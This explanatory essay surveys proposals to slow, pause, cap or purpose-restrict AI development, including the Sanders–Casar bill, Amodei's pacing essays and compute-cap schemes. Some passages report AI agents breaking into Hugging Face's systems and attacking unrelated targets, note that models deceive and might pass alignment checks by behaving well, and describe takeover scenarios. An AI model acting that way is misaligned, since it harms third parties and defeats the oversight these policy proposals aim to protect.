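# Should AI development be slowed, capped in scale or limited to priority uses such as medical research?

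## What slowing, capping and restricting AI mean

People who want to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) agree that companies should not simply build the most capable systems they can as fast as they can, but they differ on what to do instead and why. Some would slow development or pause part of it, while others would set a legal maximum on the size of AI models or allow AI only for listed uses such as medical research. Their reasons range from fear that people will lose control of the technology to the view that the money and electricity it uses would do more good elsewhere.

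### How developers build and run a model

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, computers repeatedly run the function on examples, measure how far its output is from the correct one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Post-training consists of further, usually smaller, rounds of training that turn the raw model into a usable assistant or improve a particular skill. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time someone types a question into a chatbot.

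All of this takes compute, meaning both the calculation and the chips that perform it. People in the field measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, in a training run. The European Commission estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) costs an eight-figure sum. The largest runs in 2025 probably used more than ten times that much compute, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, a summary of a scientific assessment. More compute generally makes a model more capable. So do better training methods, and this algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability over time.

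Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a narrow model. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, but it cannot draft a letter. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is general-purpose because it can draft a letter, fix a computer program and explain a paper on protein folding. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 97* describes a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the Commission's rule of thumb, which is that a general-purpose model is trained with at least 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Under the guidelines, a model trained with less computation may still count as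 general-purpose, and one trained with more may not. A law that identifies general-purpose models only by their training computation can therefore misclassify some of them.

### From the 2023 letter to the bills of 2026

The demand for a halt became widely known in March 2023, about a week after the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and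 the letter's page now lists 31,810 signatures. The letter called for a verifiable pause but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how anyone would verify it. No pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 at the time; it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

As of December 2026, the strongest general-purpose models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Some of the executives who sell these models now warn of catastrophe. In the November midterm elections, the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best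 humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) has been in committee since September, and that Sanders will reintroduce it in January.

### Five proposals

| Proposal | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Speed: capability grows at a lower rate | Any capability, size or use, only later |
| Pause | Time: some kind of development halts until a date or a condition | Models already in service, work outside the halted kind, and everything once the pause ends |
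| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Capability: nobody may build or run such a system | Weaker systems of any size, at any speed, for any use |
| Compute cap | Size: nobody may train or run a model with more than a legal maximum of compute | Any model under the maximum, whatever it can do |
| Purpose restriction | Use: developers or users may pursue only listed ends | Any speed, size or capability within the list |

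A slowdown reduces the pace of AI development without stopping it. OpenAI described one before the 2023 letter, when it wrote that the leading developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models." The letter quoted that line with approval but called for a stop. Politicians also blur the two. Sanders summed up his bill to the Associated Press as "slow it down," according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), but the bill combines a pause with a ban and doesn't limit the pace of development.

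Pauses differ mostly in how they end. The 2023 letter proposed a pause of at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought that was far too short and wanted a halt with no end date. Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced development would resume once a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a review process for models. Such a pause could last a year, or indefinitely if Congress never gets the agency working. A condition can also start a pause. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to halt or delay work if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor the pledge.

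Superintelligence is difficult to define for the purposes of a ban. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while the Associated Press account uses only "exceeds." A system that merely matches people falls well short of superintelligence in the usual sense, and a prosecutor could argue that some chatbots on sale in 2026 already qualify. The bill also deliberately covers systems below superintelligence. It would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

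The campaign group ControlAI wrote Britain's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence without reference to human intelligence, as AI that could damage the country's security by neutralizing or circumventing the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would also make it a crime to pursue automated AI research, on the theory that using AI to improve AI leads to superintelligence. An individual convicted of developing superintelligence could face life in prison.

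A "ban" can be temporary. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signers of a 2025 statement ask for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and ..." and strong public support for it. This would pause work on one capability and set a demanding condition for resuming it.

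A compute cap prohibits training runs above a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP. It is easy to confuse with a compute threshold, which is also expressed in FLOP but does not prohibit larger runs. Under the European Union's threshold, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as posing "systemic risk." Its developer takes on extra duties but may go on to train a model ten times larger. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines an international cap, under which states would also gather AI chips into monitored data centers and track chip production so that all new chips go to those centers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes a cap, preventing training runs beyond a critical amount of compute, but calls the mechanism a "Compute Pause Button."

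*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments should set conservative limits on the size of training runs in advance, because no reliable method predicts when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. A regulator can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, whereas testers can examine a model's abilities only once there is something to test. But a cap on training does nothing about models that already exist, so Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat the powers to restrict training, inference and post-training as separate capacities. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, they argue, governments would have to restrict inference.

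Purpose restrictions are the least developed of the three in legislation. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs," but the bill spares medical tools only because they are not advanced enough to be covered. An advanced medical model would get no exemption for its purpose. The British draft comes a little closer to providing what a purpose restriction would need. It would require designated compute suppliers to keep a register of customers and, as far as the supplier knows, what each customer uses the compute for, but it does not say which purposes are acceptable.

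A rule limiting AI to certain purposes could also apply to either development or use. It could let companies train models only for those purposes, or let them train any model but restrict who can run it and for what.

### Hard cases

Suppose a university group trains a small model on virus data that turns out to be good at designing pathogens. A compute cap would not cover it, and neither would a slowdown or pause aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A ban on superintelligence in the strict sense would not apply either, because the model is capable in only one subject. A restriction to medical uses might even favor the project if the group was working on vaccines. The precursor clause in the Sanders–Casar bill would probably cover the model, because it lists help with designing biological weapons and does not depend on model size. The British draft also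 lists developing biological weapons as a precursor skill, but only where the system can do it "independently," with no meaningful human direction, so it could exclude a model that assists an expert who stays in charge.

If an owner runs a very large general-purpose model only in hospitals, a purpose restriction on use would allow it, but a compute cap would prohibit it, since a cap counts operations regardless of their purpose. A ban on superintelligence would apply only if the model were capable enough, in which case good intentions would not help. Under the British draft, a plan "to produce benefits of any kind" is no defense to deliberate development. The permission under a purpose restriction is also less secure than it looks, because the hospital limit depends on the owner's contracts and access controls. Anyone who stole the parameters, or the same owner after a change of management,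 could use them for quite different work.

A cancer laboratory that uses a general chatbot to write analysis code and read papers is the most ordinary of these cases and the hardest for purpose restrictions to handle. The developer did not train the chatbot for any particular purpose. A restriction on development would forbid the chatbot, so the laboratory would lose it. A restriction on use would let the laboratory keep it but take it away from most of the developer's other customers, which leaves open who would pay for the next version. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter covered only the training of stronger systems. Developers were to keep making existing ones more accurate and reliable, so the laboratory would have kept its chatbot and waited longer for a stronger one. A compute cap would have the same effect if the chatbot's training and operation stayed under the limit.

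The last case is a real bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March. It would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers any site that develops or operates AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with densely powered server racks or liquid cooling. The bill has no FLOP limit and no rule on training, so a company could train the largest model its existing chips allow.

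The bill would pause the construction of AI data centers, not AI development itself. The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws on several subjects, including federal review of AI products, job displacement and household electricity bills, and had expressly lifted it. It would more likely slow AI development than pause it, because the supply of compute in the United States would stop growing while algorithmic progress continued. Companies might try to build abroad instead, so the bill would bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. It doesn't distinguish among uses, because the cancer laboratory's chatbot runs in the same data centers as everything else. A pure compute cap, by contrast, would let developers build as many data centers as they liked, provided no single model exceeded the limit.

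Someone can therefore consistently support one of these measures and oppose the others. A homeowner angry about electricity bills may want the data center moratorium and have no view on superintelligence. A person who fears loss of control may want superintelligence banned but ordinary medical chatbots improved faster. Someone who considers most AI use trivial but hopes for new cancer drugs has reason to support restricting AI to priority uses and to oppose a general slowdown, which would also delay medical models.

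Positions in the current debate split in similar ways. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he asked for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban. Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents. In Britain, Sobel's bill is unlikely to pass because private members' bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support the bill but has not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks.

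## The argument for slowing AI development

The argument for a slowdown has four premises:

1. AI's capabilities are growing faster than the work that keeps AI safe.
2. The resulting gap could cause severe harm.
3. Developers and governments would use extra time to close the gap.
4. The harm avoided would exceed the cost of the delay.

Safety work here includes alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, as well as computer security, monitoring, outside audits and law. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, uses the term "capability restraint" for holding back AI's abilities. Its basic case is that safety progress takes time and that developers need enough of it at every stage. The fourth premise requires weighing costs against benefits, which the philosopher Nick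 Bostrom has tried to do with a mathematical model. The other three are claims about AI and the people who build it, and events in 2026 are relevant to all of them.

### Whether capabilities are outrunning safety work

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models now do part of the work of building the next ones. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, a better model speeds up the research that produces its successor, so progress accelerates. Amodei fears that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

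Some measurements support the argument for slowing AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). There are also signs that safety testing has fallen behind, as models have exceeded the range of one of the main tests of what they can do unsupervised. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who points out that METR could not evaluate models' autonomy beyond about 13 hours.

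Hammond also fitted a straight line to the release dates of frontier models and projected roughly one new model a day by January 2027. This is much weaker evidence, because companies choose their release dates and Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models. Hammond suspected that most new models would stay private by then.

The main problem with the first premise is that it compares a rate with a decent measure to one without, since progress in alignment has no accepted unit. The acceleration might also help both sides. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding. If AI doubles the speed of safety work too, the gap needn't widen.

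Security flaws are probably the easy case, though, because an engineer can check whether a fix works. Checking whether a model has the goals its developers intended is harder, since a model with other goals might behave well just to pass the check. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous." The premise looks sound for testing and alignment but doubtful for ordinary computer security.

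### Whether the gap could cause severe harm

Amodei's second reason was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents, during an evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about the same misbehavior in more capable agents. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

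This is an extrapolation from one small event. It assumes that capability keeps rising quickly and that alignment doesn't improve along with it, so it depends on the first premise. Some people inside the companies fear far worse. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, puts about a 40% chance on an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction, or worse. He also calls his numbers "very approximate vibes" that change from day to day, so a calculation can't rely on them much.

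A skeptic could accept Amodei's account of the incident and still doubt that speed caused it. Perhaps OpenAI simply isolated and monitored its agents badly, which it could fix without delaying its next model. Amodei anticipates this objection and says it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Senator Sanders added, in an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that Meta had reported one as well. Haste is a plausible common cause when several competitors make the same kind of mistake within months of one another, though they may also have copied the same careless habits.

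Dean Ball, a policy writer who supports preparing for a slowdown, expects things to go "extraordinarily well" given even moderate prudence. Mowshowitz answers that Ball doesn't expect the same kind of superintelligence that Mowshowitz and others do, and that most sincere disagreements about AI policy stem from differences in how much progress people foresee. That seems right about this premise. Someone who thinks AI will level off near its present abilities has little reason to fear a botnet that takes over the internet, but moderate prudence should give little reassurance to anyone who expects AI to far surpass people soon.

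### "Pause to do what?"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expressed the objection to the third premise by asking, "Pause to do what?" A delay doesn't make anything safer by itself. If researchers don't know which experiments to run, or can learn what they need only from models that don't exist yet, the world will face the same danger a year later, no better prepared.

Amodei thinks the decisive question in 2023, when the first prominent calls for a pause appeared, was what developers could learn by slowing down. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, felt like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." He believes developers can learn an almost endless amount from the models of 2026 about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they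 don't. In his view, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

This reply works only if current models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough. The next generation will presumably be more instructive, and someone could use that to put off slowing down indefinitely. But models now deceive, cheat and attack, the behaviors safety researchers most want to understand, so the bacteria comparison no longer fits.

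Mowshowitz also reproduces Thomas's list of what he would do with slower development:

- much better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- a well-funded group of independent auditors with plenty of practice
- stronger mechanisms for controlling AI systems
- automated alignment research
- detailed outside investigations of individual incidents
- better preparation for biological attacks

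Patel's question is a weak objection to some of these. Training auditors, investigating incidents and preparing for biological attacks require money, staff and months of work, but not a scientific breakthrough. Interpretability and alignment might require one, and nobody knows how long that would take.

Lifland accepts that more time would help but thinks Amodei wants far too little of it. He doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown.

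Companies may not use the time well unless someone makes them. A developer that stops training could have its researchers design the next model in preparation for the end of the pause. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that improve its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now following, according to Parekh. But Anthropic is doing this voluntarily, and its chief executive believes in the argument for slowing development. Mowshowitz likes the idea of requiring each developer to reserve a minimum share of its compute for alignment and safety, though he concedes that it would be hard to define what counts. Amodei mentions that the public would also have longer to debate how it wants AI used, which depends less on the companies.

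### How Amodei's position changed

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei dismissed halting or even substantially slowing AI development as "fundamentally untenable." He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw room only for a "slight moderation," in which the democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully.

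By September he was telling the industry that it must slow down, though he added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Hammond, for instance, suggests narrow exemptions from antitrust law. In the third, democratic and authoritarian governments try to coordinate, with serious attention to verifying compliance.

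Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do. He also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

In November, Amodei (2026) partly answered the first complaint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and limits on models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. Under the law, the government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a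 developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

In the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. This position is consistent with his speed limit, because a waiting period slows progress without halting it. It fits less well with his fifth element, because a developer whose model failed the safety test would have to stop training or deploying it until its safeguards caught up. That would be a conditional pause, at least for that developer.

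Amodei's figures are also hard to reconcile. In September he wanted an extra year or two. In November, as Parekh reports, he noted that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A slowdown that uses up only the American lead would therefore be shorter than he asked for, unless export controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too. Lifland raises this problem and complains that the second essay says little about international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the assumption that "the right choices" can make the risks very small. He grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but thinks that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it.

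### Support inside the industry

Amodei took the word "pacing" from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI company employees published in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signers on July 28. The list later grew to 1,171 and includes Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate until no one can understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

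The signers are asking for a way to slow AI development, but they don't specify when it should be used. Ball, who signed, says that most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Daniel Eth, a writer on AI safety whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a giant rocket engine onto the back. Sanders, in his August letter, described the signers as asking for "a pause button," which overstates their request.

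Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The 2023 letter had no such backing from the leading developers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected the same day that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was the greater danger, although his chief scientist had signed. Other critics suspected the companies of using regulation to change the terms of competition because they were starting to fall behind.

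Several of Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with his September essay. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right," and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing development (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Parekh also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed within hours, and names Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, as the dissenter. Hassabis was more cautious than the others (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*), but in July he had already proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary.

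President Trump pushed back later in September, telling the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

Executives who praise restraint while they continue to compete weaken the objection that people who want a slowdown don't understand the technology. But their praise is poor evidence that any of them would slow down without a rule that bound the others, and the employees' statement says explicitly that competition discourages slowing down.

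### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar want much more than pacing. In his August letter, Sanders told the companies that the time had come to honor their earlier pledges to halt or delay work, and that senators would act if the companies didn't. He and Casar published their bill on September 23, eleven days after Amodei's essay.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It defines this as any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The ban also covers systems that someone could easily modify to match or exceed human abilities across such a range, so a developer couldn't escape it by switching off a few abilities before an inspection.

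A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the rules that end the pause on advanced AI. According to Roll Call, developers would then submit their plans to the department before starting work and obtain its final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise both the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. Companies that violate the ban or the pause would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty." People who do so could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

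The bill has no exemption for narrow or medical AI, but most narrow models would fall outside the first part of the definition because they lack breadth. The second part does not require breadth, but a tumor detector seems unlikely to have the capabilities it covers, such as overthrowing a government.

Some of the companies' own employees support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, goes further than the bill in one respect. He thinks the danger is already high enough for a company to stop capabilities research on its own, and that this would make it easier for the others to stop.

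Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls, but the pause wouldn't wait for either. Lifland defends pausing first. His group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown like the one in the group's AI 2040 plan. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

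The bill answers Patel more clearly than Amodei does. Its pause is for setting up an agency and writing rules, and Congress knows how to do both. But this is also a weakness, because development could resume once the rules existed, even if no one had learned to align the systems.

### What each instrument would slow

"Slowing AI" can mean delaying new models, the research behind them or their spread through the economy, and the available policy tools affect different parts of that process. In the table, a token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Companies commonly charge customers by the token.

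| Instrument | What it slows directly | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Use of finished models, by making it dearer | Training, and research inside the companies if the tax covers only sales |
| Pause on training runs | Arrival of new models | Use of existing models and research into better methods |
| Waiting period before a new model may do AI research | The loop in which each model helps build the next | Training, sales and safety work |
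| Cap on compute for AI research | Experiments, whether people or AI systems run them | Sale and use of existing models |
| Capability threshold | Models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | Any model that passes the test |

A tax on tokens sold to customers fits the argument for slowing AI development poorly, because it would raise costs for a hospital but not for a developer running thousands of its own agents on AI research. It might eventually slow frontier development by cutting the revenue that funds new models. A tax that also covered developers' internal use would apply directly to that research, since AI agents consume tokens as they work, but safety researchers would pay it too unless the law exempted them.

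Pausing training runs may achieve surprisingly little. Lifland estimates that delaying one run of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days if research continued. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect is probably small because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the delayed run would benefit from those improvements. A pause that also stopped research would have a much larger effect, which is why Lifland's group asks for one.

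Limits on AI doing AI research address Amodei's first reason, and the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* calls them the biggest question in the pacing debate. Lifland's group modeled how much the waiting period would delay two milestones: an AI that equals the best human AI researchers and so automates the field completely, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks. These are medians of wide distributions, and for the longer wait the group generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. The later milestone is delayed more, presumably because more generations of models have had to wait by then.

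Even the longer wait gains only months, while Amodei asked for a year or two and Lifland for many years. Lifland would therefore lengthen the wait, and he prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research to Amodei's capability thresholds. Thresholds have the advantage of stopping only the models that fail a safety test, but someone must judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A waiting period needs less judgment, since an inspector with access to a company's systems could check when a model started doing research. The inspector would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable than the last, and whether an experiment counts as safety work, which Anthropic exempts from its own 14-day wait.

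## The argument for developing AI only for chosen purposes

A slowdown delays every use of AI, including the ones almost everyone wants. People who would develop AI only for chosen purposes hope to avoid delaying those. They reason that the benefits society values most, such as new medicines and better weather forecasts, come from well-defined tasks, and that narrow models do those tasks well without ever-larger general models. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI researchers, Ralston (2026) grants that advanced AI will save lives but argues that specialized systems such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars can do so without superintelligence.

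The argument also assumes that someone can choose the purposes by a rule that others can accept, and that a system built or licensed for one purpose will be used only for that purpose. Its supporters discuss these practical assumptions less.

### Four versions of the claim

Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), told an audience at MIT that the scale of AI development "is unnecessary," according to MIT News' *What's the right path for AI?*. She pointed to the energy and water that the largest data centers consume and to the gig workers who enter data by hand. As a better path, she cited AlphaFold, which she described as small, devoted to one problem and trained on carefully selected protein data. She also praised tools that forecast extreme weather or make buildings more efficient.

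AlphaFold takes little computing power to run. In the April 2026 video interview *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, whose company built AlphaFold, told Abram that he once worked out how long it would take to predict the structure of every known protein. At ten seconds each, 200 million proteins would keep about 63 machines busy for a year.

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to systems without a defined task. In *Frugal AI*, Gebru (2026) contrasts speech recognition, where engineers know what should go in and come out, with ChatGPT, which accepts anything and can produce anything. She thinks such a system will never be safe. Her example is Whisper, OpenAI's model for transcribing and translating speech, which some doctors use for patient notes. Whisper sometimes adds text that nobody spoke, and it once transcribed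 a remark about a necklace as a description of a killing with a "terror knife." She says older speech recognition made mistakes but did not invent whole passages.

Whisper's largest version has only about 1.5 billion parameters, so it is a poor example of the "one giant model" she criticizes, though it illustrates the danger of loosely constrained output. The difference matters for policy because much of Hao's objection would disappear if someone built an equally good chatbot with a hundredth of the compute, but Gebru's would not. Gebru had mixed feelings about the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek because it was still a large language model, and she asks why anyone needs chatbots at all.

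Gebru proposes that small organizations share data and offer their tools through a common interface. Her examples are Te Hiku Media, which works on the Māori language, and similar groups for Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages. Money is one obstacle. When Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, some potential investors told the small groups to close. DAIR found that it could buy its own computing cluster for $400,000, compared with almost $2 million a year for equivalent cloud services. Before electricity and staff costs, the cluster would pay for itself in under three months.

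Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, worries mainly about losing control of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He would prohibit that combination through measures including compute caps and strict liability, and encourage "Tool AI" that stays under human control. He would allow an autonomous bidding program or a highly intelligent Go program, because each has only one of the three properties. Systems with two would need much more careful management.

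Aguirre's proposal restricts purposes only in a loose sense, because its limit depends on what a system can do. An advertising tool would be as legal as a cancer tool. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost." Aguirre answers that people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas they may not recover from building it too early. He doesn't claim that tools are harmless, and they could still help someone make chemical weapons, displace workers or manipulate people.

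Hassabis presents the idea more as a regret than a proposal. In 2025 he told The Guardian that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory longer and his company would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer." In the same interview, he predicted that AI would bring change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps ten times faster (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*).

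When Abram read him the remark about the laboratory, he said he had wanted the best scientists to work toward AGI together, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to make sure they understood each step. That might have taken a decade or two longer, but narrow systems would have delivered cures, materials and energy in the meantime. Unlike Gebru, he still wanted AGI eventually, and he listed advantages of what happened instead: progress is faster, the public can try nearly the newest models and adjust gradually, and millions of users expose flaws that a company's own testers miss.

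Hassabis has continued to express some sympathy for slower AI development. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes him in January saying of the shortages holding AI back that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," and reports that he wanted the industry to do more science. But The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), which identifies him as Google DeepMind's chair, reports that he wants a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, a position well short of restricting AI to science.

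### Whether useful models need to be large

The most detailed evidence for Hao's side comes from Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. They dispute the common beliefs that scale is what improves AI and that every interesting problem needs a large model. On benchmarks for medical images, object detection, tables of data and text, they find that performance rises with scale and then flattens. Performance also varies as much among models of about the same size as it does between models of different sizes.

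Proponents of this approach cite modest systems as examples. One model detects objects well using 0.7 gigabytes of memory. On the tables of data that businesses keep, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. A robot that serves dishes uses an image network with 11 million parameters, which fits in 22 megabytes. In one study of epilepsy patients, simple regression predicted seizures as well as deep learning did. Meanwhile, large models have been doubling in size every five months, while the price of memory has hardly changed in a decade.

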